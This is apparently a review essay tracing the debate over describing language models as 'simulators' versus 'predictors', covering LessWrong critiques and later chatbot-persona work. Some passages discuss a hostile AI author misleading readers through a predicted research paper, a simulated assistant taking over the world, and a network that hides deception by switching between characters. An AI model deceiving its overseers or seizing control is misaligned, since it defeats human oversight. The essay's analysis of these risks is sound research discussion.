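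1. Developers train a model to predict text, and it acquires no goals of its own.
2. They write a prompt that would exist only if alignment research had gone well, such as the first page of a 2060 paper that solves a major problem.
3. The model's probabilities reflect the kinds of world that might contain this page, and the authors who might have written it.
4. The model continues the paper as one of those authors would.
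5. Researchers check the result and use whatever holds up.

This is the same technique as Sabeti's "award-winning" short story, on a much larger scale. The model doesn't have to want to help anyone, because a useful paper is the likely continuation.

The main difficulty is that the most likely author of the predicted paper may be an AI. If AI systems write most research by 2060, and some of them are hostile to people, an accurate prediction of a hostile system's paper will include whatever that system would write to mislead its readers. A predictor with no goals could still produce a dangerous document.

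Suppose the model assigns a 2% probability to futures in which people write the paper, 3% to futures in which a trustworthy AI writes it, and 5% to futures in which a hostile AI writes something that looks like it. Once the prompt shows that the paper exists, these figures become 20%, 30% and 50%. The developers might add news reports of a worldwide ban on advanced AI in 2030 to the prompt. If the ban makes the human futures five times less likely and the AI futures 50 times less likely, the chance of a hostile author falls to 18%. That is still far too high, and because the new prompt describes a stranger world, there is less reason to trust the model's predictions.

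The developers would also have to make the prompt convincing. No training document comes from 2060, but plenty of science fiction is set around then, so a model like GPT-3 would probably write a story about a breakthrough, with a paper that only sounded right.

Steiner raised a related problem in the comments on *Simulators*. Steiner argued that the characters have the knowledge, so people have to specify a character who knows the answer before they can get it. In Steiner's view, simulating a person writing a diary is safe, but simulating someone who quickly finds a cure for Alzheimer's disease is not safe by default, because no human can do that and the character must be reasoning in some inhuman way. Steiner would have wanted to know how such a reasoner was built and to test it on toy problems, which is hard with a character that exists only inside a prediction. Steiner was about evenly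 split on whether this made alignment harder or was just a new approach that few people had worked on yet.

### porby on goal agnosticism

In November 2022 the LessWrong user porby used janus's terms in a set of notes called "Simulators, constraints, and goal agnosticism". A goal-agnostic system has no preferences of its own about what happens in the world, though it may write characters who do. This resembles janus's claim that the simulator has no stake in its simulacra, but porby focused more on how training might produce such a system.

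Part of the answer is that next-token prediction constrains a network very tightly. A 2,000-token passage gives it about 2,000 corrections, one for each prediction. Reinforcement learning may give a single score for an answer of the same length, and many strategies could earn that score, including some the developers would not want. Far fewer strategies will match the right probabilities at every token.

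Training corrects a predictor's errors on its training data, so it is reasonable to expect a well-trained predictor to behave well on similar text. There is less reason to expect this on the unusual prompts that the conditioning proposals depend on, because training made no corrections there.

### Cyborgism

In the thread about RLHF, Janus described a more immediate plan for using simulators in alignment research. A commenter, elifland, understood Conjecture to be trying to automate alignment research rather than working on theory because it expected powerful AI very soon. Janus replied that full automation would be more dangerous and, in the short term, less useful. The plan was "cyborgism", in which researchers would use GPT to extend their own thinking, exploring many branches and steering them with whatever text they liked. Theorists would have to help build the tools, which were supposed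 to imitate and extend the thinking that produced good ideas. Janus preferred base models for this because instruction tuning reduced the variety of their output.

Collman replied that such tools might speed up the wrong research. Suppose they make work on dead ends ten times as fast but work on promising directions only twice as fast. Promising work would still gain if nobody changed direction, but researchers working on dead ends would look much more productive, and others might follow them. If a group that used to divide its time equally began dividing it in proportion to visible progress, only a sixth of its time would go to promising directions. Even at double speed, the group would do a third less useful work than it did without the tools.

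Collman wanted people who built such tools to have clear arguments that nothing like this was likely. Janus accepted the concern but thought nobody could give that guarantee for any research method, with or without AI. In Janus's view, the best they could do was watch for the problem and design tools that made it easier to notice. That seems a fair answer about certainty, but Collman's example suggests measuring whether the tools change what researchers work on, as well as how much they produce.

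### ChatGPT and Alexander's essay

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many people had their first long conversation with a language model that winter. ChatGPT responded as a single polite assistant, whereas janus had chosen the word "simulator" because GPT-3 could play many characters. Alignment researchers were still debating the word, and Beth Barnes published a longer critique of it at the end of December.

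In January 2023 Alexander explained the idea to the much larger readership of Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to set ChatGPT aside and remember how language models had behaved a year earlier. He thought ChatGPT was no more advanced than earlier models, but that its alien nature was better hidden. He used a drawing in which a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, stood for GPT, and a masked shoggoth stood for GPT after RLHF.

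Alexander's best illustration of why GPT was not an agent involved an old manuscript. A person who had to predict its text as accurately as possible might phone a librarian at Oxford and ask what it said. GPT would never do this, even if it could explain how to make the call. Alexander did not expect GPT-4 or GPT-5 to differ. His prediction may still hold for pure text prediction, but not for the products now called GPT, which can use tools and may well look the manuscript up.

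Alexander thought that if future superintelligent systems did resemble GPT, the danger would come mainly from the agents they simulated. Even if nobody asked for a villain, a model that had learned to play a helpful assistant might play one who took over the world to help people more effectively, including those who didn't want help.

Alexander ended the essay by applying the idea to people, which he admitted was speculative. He proposed that babies begin as pure predictors of what they see and hear. Their parents' rewards and punishments then train them to play a consistent character who pleases others, such as "Scott" in his own case, and they eventually forget that they are anything else. He suggested that when people who meditate say they have become one with the universe, they have noticed the brain's enormous model of the world, which the character normally distracts them from. The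 comparison is loose, because a baby can cry and see what happens, while GPT-3 was trained only on existing text.

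## Whether "simulator" says more than "predictor"

Beth Barnes doubted that the word "simulator" added much to saying that the model predicts which token would come next in its training data. In a post of 31 December 2022, Barnes argued that it was more useful to think about exactly what was in that data than about accurately simulating the world. Barnes called the post rough and probably uncharitable, and was not confident that anyone held the views it criticised, or that janus's essay was to blame if they did.

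### Text that nobody wrote

One of these views was that users of a very capable future model would not need its help to break into a computer, because they could have it imitate the computer instead. They would write a prompt that looked like a terminal, the window in which people type commands, and then read the files that the model printed.

Barnes objected that a prompt has no well-defined correct continuation unless that exact text was in the training data. The closest substitute is the text that would have followed if the prompt had been included, and that text may not be true. For example, if the prompt is a report of an experiment so expensive that nobody is likely to have run it, the report would probably be made up, so a good predictor would make up a result too.

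A better model would not necessarily solve the problem. A password of 12 random letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities. If nothing in the prompt or the training data reveals it, the best prediction gives every possibility the same probability, so the terminal would show a plausible password that was almost certainly wrong. Barnes also saw little point in thinking about the idea, expecting that AI would have transformed so much else by the time a model could print a particular machine's real files.

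Another example was a prompt containing the title of a blog post, "The Future Of NLP", but not its text, and then a question about what the post said about the history of the field. The model's answer was that, according to the post, natural language processing had evolved rapidly over the past few decades. Barnes suggested that the training data included many documents with missing text, perhaps because the text was in an image or software had stripped it out.

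Someone keen on the simulator idea had told Barnes that training could never teach a model to recognise this mistake, because the model was simulating a person reading a page either way. Barnes thought this was wrong. A network works quite differently when it copies a quotation from its prompt than when it invents one, and it would be surprising if nobody could detect the difference. In this case, thinking about the character had drawn attention away from a useful fact about the network.

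### Long runs and absorbed agents

Barnes took janus to expect that a simulation could run for a long time and stay reasonably accurate. Barnes expected the models of the time to drift fairly quickly, because their errors would accumulate and leave them continuing text unlike anything in their training. Later models might also identify the text as a language model's output and start to imitate older models whose output was in their training data. Something like this had already happened to janus, when Loom's documentation broke down into a column of "and"s, followed by the announcement of an essay about GPT-2.

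The essay also implied a large gulf between a network and the agents it simulates. Barnes agreed in many respects, but thought a simulated agent could quite easily become part of the network, perhaps by accident. For example, a model that knew a lot about language models might predict text better by supposing that the text came from a language model trying to predict its own training data. It could then reason about what sort of documents developers would put in a training set. The network would be running an agent that cared about accurate prediction, and janus had said that GPT was not such an agent.

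Barnes called this speculative, since the extra accuracy would have to be worth the computation it used, but still expected it to happen before any model predicted text by simulating physics. In a footnote, janus had already conceded another point, that GPT is not strictly myopic.

### Agents and parrots

A commenter replied that the word was mainly useful for correcting people who treated GPT-3 as a rational agent. Asked who had made this mistake, the commenter said it came up mostly in conversation with people who had just read introductory material on AI safety. The word also drew attention to the fact that the tokens came from many different people, which "next-token prediction" leaves out. A model trained on one person's writing would be less likely to behave differently when the prompt implied a different writer.

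The commenter thought the word also helped against the opposite mistake. Some academics called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string words together by their statistics without understanding them. The commenter guessed that this view came from experience with older, much simpler models. The idea of a simulator helped explain how a system that only learned to predict text could develop a complicated model of the world.

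Calling GPT-3 a simulator to correct someone who thinks it is an agent requires only that it can write many characters with conflicting aims, whatever happens inside it. Using the word to answer the "parrot" view makes a claim about the inside of the network. That claim depends on something closer to the strong reading, and calling GPT-3 a simulator isn't evidence for it. The commenter guessed that Barnes understood language models in more detail than most people, so the idea of a simulator would have seemed to her like a simplification.

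### One prompt, many possible sources

Early in 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, went further than Barnes and recommended that people stop using the word. Greenblatt's example was a news story from New York that begins after "John McCain was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". From a few quick samples, Greenblatt estimated that code-davinci-002 assigned a probability of about 90% to the story coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Several paragraphs later that probability might reach 100%, but the model still couldn't identify which of the paper's writers wrote the story or when it was published.

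The model's probabilities for the next word average over all the writers and dates that fit the text so far. Greenblatt argued that no single simulation of a newsroom would produce these probabilities, even for an extremely capable model. "Prediction" describes such an average better than "simulation" does.

A reader answered that they had always understood the essay this way, with GPT simulating a range of possible worlds that narrows as the prompt gets longer. Greenblatt agreed that janus had meant this, and that the essay had probably improved people's thinking on LessWrong overall. Greenblatt objected only that the ordinary meaning of "simulation" suggests something else, and apologised for making "such a narrow pedantic point". Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the conditioning proposals, had chosen "predictor" over "simulator" for similar reasons, but thought both sides were talking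 about the same thing.

"Predictor" and "simulator" arguably describe different stages of generating text. At each step the network makes a prediction, giving probabilities for the next word that cover many possible sources. Each word the sampling routine draws rules out some of those sources, so the finished story usually reads like the work of one writer, and "simulation" is a more natural name for that.

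One commenter preferred "simulator" because "predictor" hides the difference between the network and its characters, and leads people to ask whether GPT is an agent that just wants to lower its loss. Another thought the real danger was that readers imagined a simulation of physical reality, instead of treating the text as the state of the system and the network as the rule that changes it. A third blamed the essay's style, because it used the word "physics" 47 times and only the first few uses were clearly metaphorical.

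Greenblatt replied that treating the text as the state was correct but uninteresting. In the Game of Life, the next grid depends only on the present one. GPT's "state" is the whole text so far, or as much as fits in the context window. Any process can be described as a rule acting on a state if the state includes everything that has happened.

The commenter mostly agreed, but added that simulacra could not exist purely in the text either. Anyone who talks about them must also have in mind features that a reader infers from the text. This concession is important because it leaves the weak reading, taken strictly, with only tokens and a rule, and the characters were the main reason for adopting the new terms. Lu and colleagues' later work gives stronger grounds for talking about characters, since it found internal activity that corresponds to different kinds of character.

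### How a good predictor can write badly

Greenblatt's other argument was that a model can predict text well and still generate text that nobody would write. For example, a model's vocabulary could include a token that never appears in the training data. Until the token appears in the model's output, the model gives it a probability of 1% at each step and reduces all its other probabilities slightly. After that, the model generates only that token.

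During training the token never comes up, so the only cost is the small reduction in the probability of the real next token. This adds

−ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01

to the average loss. (Greenblatt's post gives 0.101, which is ten times too high, so the mistake understates the argument.) For a model with GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, the change would raise the perplexity only to about 20.7. But the chance that the token appears somewhere in a generated text of 1,000 tokens is

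1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

Nearly every text of that length would therefore contain something that no human document contains. The model could also produce any text after the token, including insults, without affecting the loss, because the token never appears in the training data.

Real training would quickly push the probability of a token that never occurs far below 1%. Even at 0.01%, the token would appear in about 9.5% of texts that long. The example shows that a low loss does not guarantee good writing, not that models are likely to fail this way.

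Greenblatt also described a case with almost no increase in the loss. A cryptographic hash is a code that is easy to calculate from a text but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose every document in the training data begins with a 30-token hash of the next 30 tokens, which are random. When a model reads a real document, it can check that the two parts match, but when it writes its own, it has to produce the hash first and then cannot find a text that fits it. After 60 tokens, the model can therefore distinguish reading from writing, and training does not constrain what it does when it is writing.

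Janus had written that training makes a model's rollouts increasingly hard to tell from its training data. Greenblatt accepted this for a model with a perfect loss, but pointed out that every model anyone will ever care about is imperfect. Base models often got stuck in repetitive loops that are very unusual in human writing, although Greenblatt was not sure that this was the same problem. Greenblatt also expected that outputs longer than a few thousand tokens would often remain easy to recognise as a model's for as long as the question mattered.

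"Predictor" is clearly the safer word, since it implies only that a model gives good probabilities for text that already exists. Greenblatt agreed with janus that the older categories of agents, oracles, genies and tools did not properly cover these models, and did not want to go back to them. Greenblatt preferred to say exactly how people had trained a model and what behaviour that training encouraged. Greenblatt saw little point in studying perfect predictors, because the world would have changed completely before anyone built something close to one.

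### Spock reviews a film that does not exist

Stuart Armstrong thought "Simulators" was excellent for breaking people's old assumptions about language models, but argued in *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* that the word could mislead. Armstrong asked ChatGPT for reviews of imaginary films by characters known for honesty, such as Spock from *Star Trek*. An honest character should admit to not having seen the film, but ChatGPT's characters reviewed the films anyway.

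Armstrong's explanation was based on what people post online. People who haven't seen a film rarely answer questions about it, so nearly all the replies come from people who have. If 1,000 people read the question and only ten have seen the film, the page may contain ten confident opinions and no replies saying "I haven't seen it". People also rarely ask about films that don't exist. A model trained on such pages will therefore predict an opinion.

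Armstrong got a similar result with websites. ChatGPT would not invent details about one imaginary site, but it confidently invented them when Armstrong asked it to compare that site with another imaginary one.

Several commenters thought the idea of a simulator could explain the reviews just as well, since ChatGPT might have been simulating Spock in a world where the film was real. Spock is himself fictional, so it is hard to say which world is right for him. A request for a review also suggests that the reviewer has watched the film. One commenter gave the example of Spock reviewing a book called "Warp Drives for Dummies", where any reader would expect the writer to make up the book's contents.

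These are reasonable readings of the prompt, but they came after the result. If Spock had admitted that he didn't know the film, people could have said that ChatGPT was simulating an honest Vulcan. One of the commenters who defended the simulator reading acknowledged that nearly every case could be reframed this way. They recommended using whichever picture helped generate ideas, and spelling out what it meant before relying on it in an argument.

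Armstrong's account does better because it includes a fact about the data, that people who know nothing about a film tend not to write about it. Someone who thought of GPT as simulating a web page, not only Spock, could have used the same fact. The reviews are also weak evidence about base models, because OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to be helpful and a refusal would have been unhelpful.

### Predicting people is harder than being one

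Others argued that because language models imitate people, they could never become much smarter than the people who wrote their training text. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what someone writes can take more intelligence than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. To write the line "391, 17, 23", a person only has to multiply 17 by 23, but a predictor sees 391 first and has to work out the factors. A computer can easily multiply primes hundreds of digits long, but factoring their product is impractical. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT to manage this, but the example shows that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. Similarly, to predict the results section of a scientific paper, a predictor has to work out what the scientists only had to report.

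A person makes a spelling mistake without trying, but a predictor has to model that person well enough to guess which mistake will come next. Yudkowsky compared this to an actress, who can accurately play someone prone to errors without being prone to them herself.

Yudkowsky also imagined a mind that hears someone making up nonsense words and assigns a 20% probability to the next one being "mongo". Most of its work would go into figuring out who was speaking and what they were likely to think of, and very little into being that person. A skilled toolmaker likewise predicts how a flint will break without behaving like a flint. Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators, and that it would be surprising if they thought the way humans do.

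The argument about ability is sound, but it doesn't really contradict janus. Under the prediction orthogonality thesis, a simulated agent is limited by the model's ability, not by that of the people in the data, and janus had also rejected the idea that a mimic can't surpass its demonstrators. The two differ in emphasis, since janus mostly discussed the characters, while Yudkowsky was interested in the mind needed to predict them.

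Joe Collman had worried that the word "simulator" would encourage motte-and-bailey arguments, and one reviewer accused *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* of making one. Its title is a claim about what GPTs are, but its examples show only that their training task is prediction. Other readers objected to the claim that this task is harder than being a human, since almost any task, including chess, is harder than being a human if it demands a perfect score. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant only that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level.

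*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, makes a related point using a theory from neuroscience that the brain organises itself by constantly predicting what it will sense next, and so builds a model of the world that includes things such as tigers. Few people would conclude from this that a person is only a predictor of sensations. The name of a training task is therefore weak evidence of what the trained system has become, and this applies to "predictor" as much as to "simulator".

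### Habryka's review

LessWrong's users reassess older posts each year, and in January 2024 they were reviewing those from 2022. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wrote on 8 January that the essay's core thesis was wrong and that many people had drawn confident but mistaken conclusions from it.

For Habryka, a simulator works out how a system changes from one moment to the next and applies that rule repeatedly until it reaches the time being predicted. Habryka doubted that GPT-4 did anything like this internally. Suppose a page shows a hash followed by the text that produced it. The person who made the page started with the text, calculated its hash, then pasted the hash first. Stepping through that person's thoughts from the hash onwards would be very unlikely to produce the text. A network that predicted the text correctly would have to work it out directly from the hash.

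Habryka expected the same in less extreme cases. An actor playing a historical figure thinks about the period, notices which scenes will be difficult, and may use modern knowledge to solve a problem before working out how the character could have thought of the solution. Little of this resembles how the character thinks. GPT could likewise portray a person convincingly by methods quite unlike that person's thinking.

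Charlie Steiner and others replied that Habryka was attacking the strong reading, which they did not think the essay supported. A commenter suggested that the problem would be resolved by distinguishing "behavioral" simulators, which reproduce a system's output, from "procedural" ones, which also reproduce how the system works. Another compared GPT with GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model that learned patterns from past weather. Conventional forecasting instead divides the atmosphere into small cells and calculates how they affect one another.

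One commenter accepted the weak reading but disliked the sentence "GPT is a simulator" because it implied that people knew what was happening inside the network and that the network would always behave this way. "GPT currently produces simulations" would claim only what people had observed. This is probably the best wording anyone offered, though it is less memorable.

### Whether the idea predicts anything

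Habryka did not think the weak reading was a good defense of the essay, because it seemed to apply to almost anything that runs in steps. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, also considers a game move by move along many branches, but calling it a simulator doesn't help anyone guess how it will play. Steiner answered that nobody can give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and expect it to continue like Carlsen. Its training pushes it towards the best move in every position, while GPT's training teaches it to choose moves according to who is playing.

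Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, reviewed janus's nine reasons for choosing the word. Shah thought that seven were basically correct, that one was not really a claim, and that the last, that a model must simulate something to do anything, was either false or empty. Shah also drew a practical rule from the essay. To guess what a base model will write, a person should work out which real process most likely produced the prompt, then guess what that process would write next.

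Shah acknowledged that the rule fails for the list of primes but still considered it a good first approximation. Habryka thought the rule merely restated the training task, like telling someone to predict AlphaZero by finding the moves most likely to win, which is nearly useless advice.

The comparison is a little unfair to Shah's rule. Most people can't find AlphaZero's moves because they aren't good enough at chess, but they know roughly how fan fiction differs from an award-winning short story. Arram Sabeti guessed in advance how GPT-3's stories would rank under four introductions, and in his own judgment he was right. But Habryka is correct that the rule follows from the training task. A person who thought of GPT-3 as a predictor, and remembered who had written its training text, would make the same guess.

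Steiner also conceded that thinking of a model as a simulator was no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction. But Steiner said the word sometimes combined several ideas, which made it easier to think of new ones, and found the idea especially useful for writing prompts for base models.

Habryka also listed bad predictions that people had based on the essay. Some said that base models could not be aware of their own situation. Others said that language models could never exceed humans at various tasks, including some at which they already did. Others thought that larger models would only produce more faithful simulations, so building them carried almost no risk. Habryka believed, but was not certain, that the essay itself made these predictions.

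The essay contradicts at least some of these ideas. Janus wrote that a good enough predictor would be more formidable than anyone it predicts, and left open whether simulators would be inner-aligned. But readers may have got such ideas from LessWrong's summary page, which said that language models simulate "the mechanics underlying our world". Shah agreed that this was an overclaim. The page has since changed to describe the process that produced the text.

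In 2024 an Effective Altruism Forum post argued against treating language models as beings with moral standing, and said that nobody seemed to have disagreed with janus's essay. violet hour corrected this by pointing to Habryka's review and to more qualified criticism from another researcher, Alex Turner. Turner credited janus with noticing how wrong earlier speculation had been, but thought the idea of simulation explained very little. Saying that GPT-4 was simulating someone who would say a certain thing does little to explain why GPT-4 said it.

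Turner also cited the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A". A clever character inside the model would surely make the connection. This is weak evidence against the essay, which did not suggest that such a character controlled the model. Another commenter pointed out that people have a similar weakness. Language students usually find it easier to recall what a foreign word means than to produce the word from its meaning.

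### An obvious idea with a useful name

nostalgebraist, who had spent years experimenting with GPT models, found the essay underwhelming at first because it seemed to say what any heavy user already knew. The name turned out to matter more than expected. nostalgebraist had often come across claims about GPT that felt wrong and had needed a separate argument against each. Now it was enough to say that the other person wasn't thinking of GPT as a simulator.

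According to nostalgebraist, people who appeared to agree with the essay still confused all the characters a model could write with its response to one prompt, or with the behaviour that raters rewarded. They then described the model as a Buddhist, or as hungry for power, as if it had one personality. nostalgebraist thought AI safety researchers had not fully absorbed the lesson either, because they kept looking for exotic ways an AI might deceive people and paid too little attention to the possibility that an AI which behaves like a human might do harm for ordinary human reasons.

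Shah looked at three discussions in which nostalgebraist had used the essay this way and broadly agreed with the point in all of them. In two, the point was a direct response to a fairly popular view. This is some evidence that the word "simulator" was useful, though three examples chosen by its defender can't show how often it misled other people. Shah was more worried than nostalgebraist about a vastly larger base model, because of arguments like the one about the gremlins and the ice-cream maker.

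In a review of the essay, janus wrote that it contained mostly "obvious and uncontroversial things". Janus thought that most readers who found it controversial had misunderstood it, although some had correctly guessed at other things janus believed. Janus was tired of being asked to defend the essay but still hoped people would work out exactly where the comparison with physics holds and where it fails. Janus would consider it an abject failure if the essay turned out to be janus's most important contribution.

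This fits the view of Steiner and Shah, who found no claims in the essay about how the network works. Even if they are right about the essay, the word "simulator" can mislead. Habryka, a careful reader who had followed language models closely, took it to describe a mechanism.

### The word after tuning

Shah defended the essay only as an account of base models, which Habryka thought had become almost irrelevant by 2024. Another reviewer said the debate about a model trained purely on human text had little practical importance by then, because developers also used synthetic data and human feedback. If "simulator" applies only to base models, few people use the systems it describes.

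nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, tried to extend the idea to chatbots. The essay starts, as janus's did, from how a model learns to infer what sort of writer produced a text. Developers then ask it to write as a helpful AI assistant, but when they first did this the training data contained no such assistant. A model asked to continue a speech by a famous politician has a great deal to go on. For the assistant, it had a short description and some training in being helpful, honest and harmless, which left most of the character blank. People then wrote about the resulting chatbots, and later models learned from those descriptions what an AI assistant was supposed to be like.

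Hubinger, who had preferred "predictor" in 2023, wrote that he basically agreed with everything in nostalgebraist's essay except the idea that discussing possible alignment problems has a substantial effect. His choice of word had evidently not kept him from reaching nearly the same view of chatbots as nostalgebraist. Thinking in terms of characters immediately raises the question of who the assistant is, which "predictor" alone would not have suggested.

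Marks and colleagues described a range of views on how far a chatbot's character explains its behaviour. At one end is the shoggoth, an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. This second view is close to janus's simulator, except that tuning may have added a few simple mechanisms, such as a filter for sexual content.

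Some of their evidence favours the operating system. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with several lines of computer code instead of a poem, as though the request were part of a programmer's file. A network with a settled personality of its own would have been unlikely to do this. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a recipe for anthrax, again outside a chat, it always changed the subject, whereas an accurate predictor would have continued the recipe.

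They also explained how a network could deceive people even though none of its characters lied. Suppose a base model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob sincerely doesn't know about them and Alice is never asked, so a researcher who examined only the characters would find no dishonesty and would miss the deception in how the network switches between them.

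Janus's distinction helps describe this case, but the case undermines the essay's reassuring claim that the network had no stake in what its characters did. "Predictor" fits no better, because the switch doesn't predict anything in human text. Developers greatly increased the amount of tuning during 2025. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the idea of a single character becoming less useful over that year, but they thought it might in future.

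In 2026, nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistants' personalities seemed to be growing less coherent even as the models became more capable. Older chatbots seemed strikingly repetitive and uniform by comparison. This is one person's impression, as the title indicates, not a measurement. If it is right, the Assistant's character may become a poorer guide to what a chatbot will do next.
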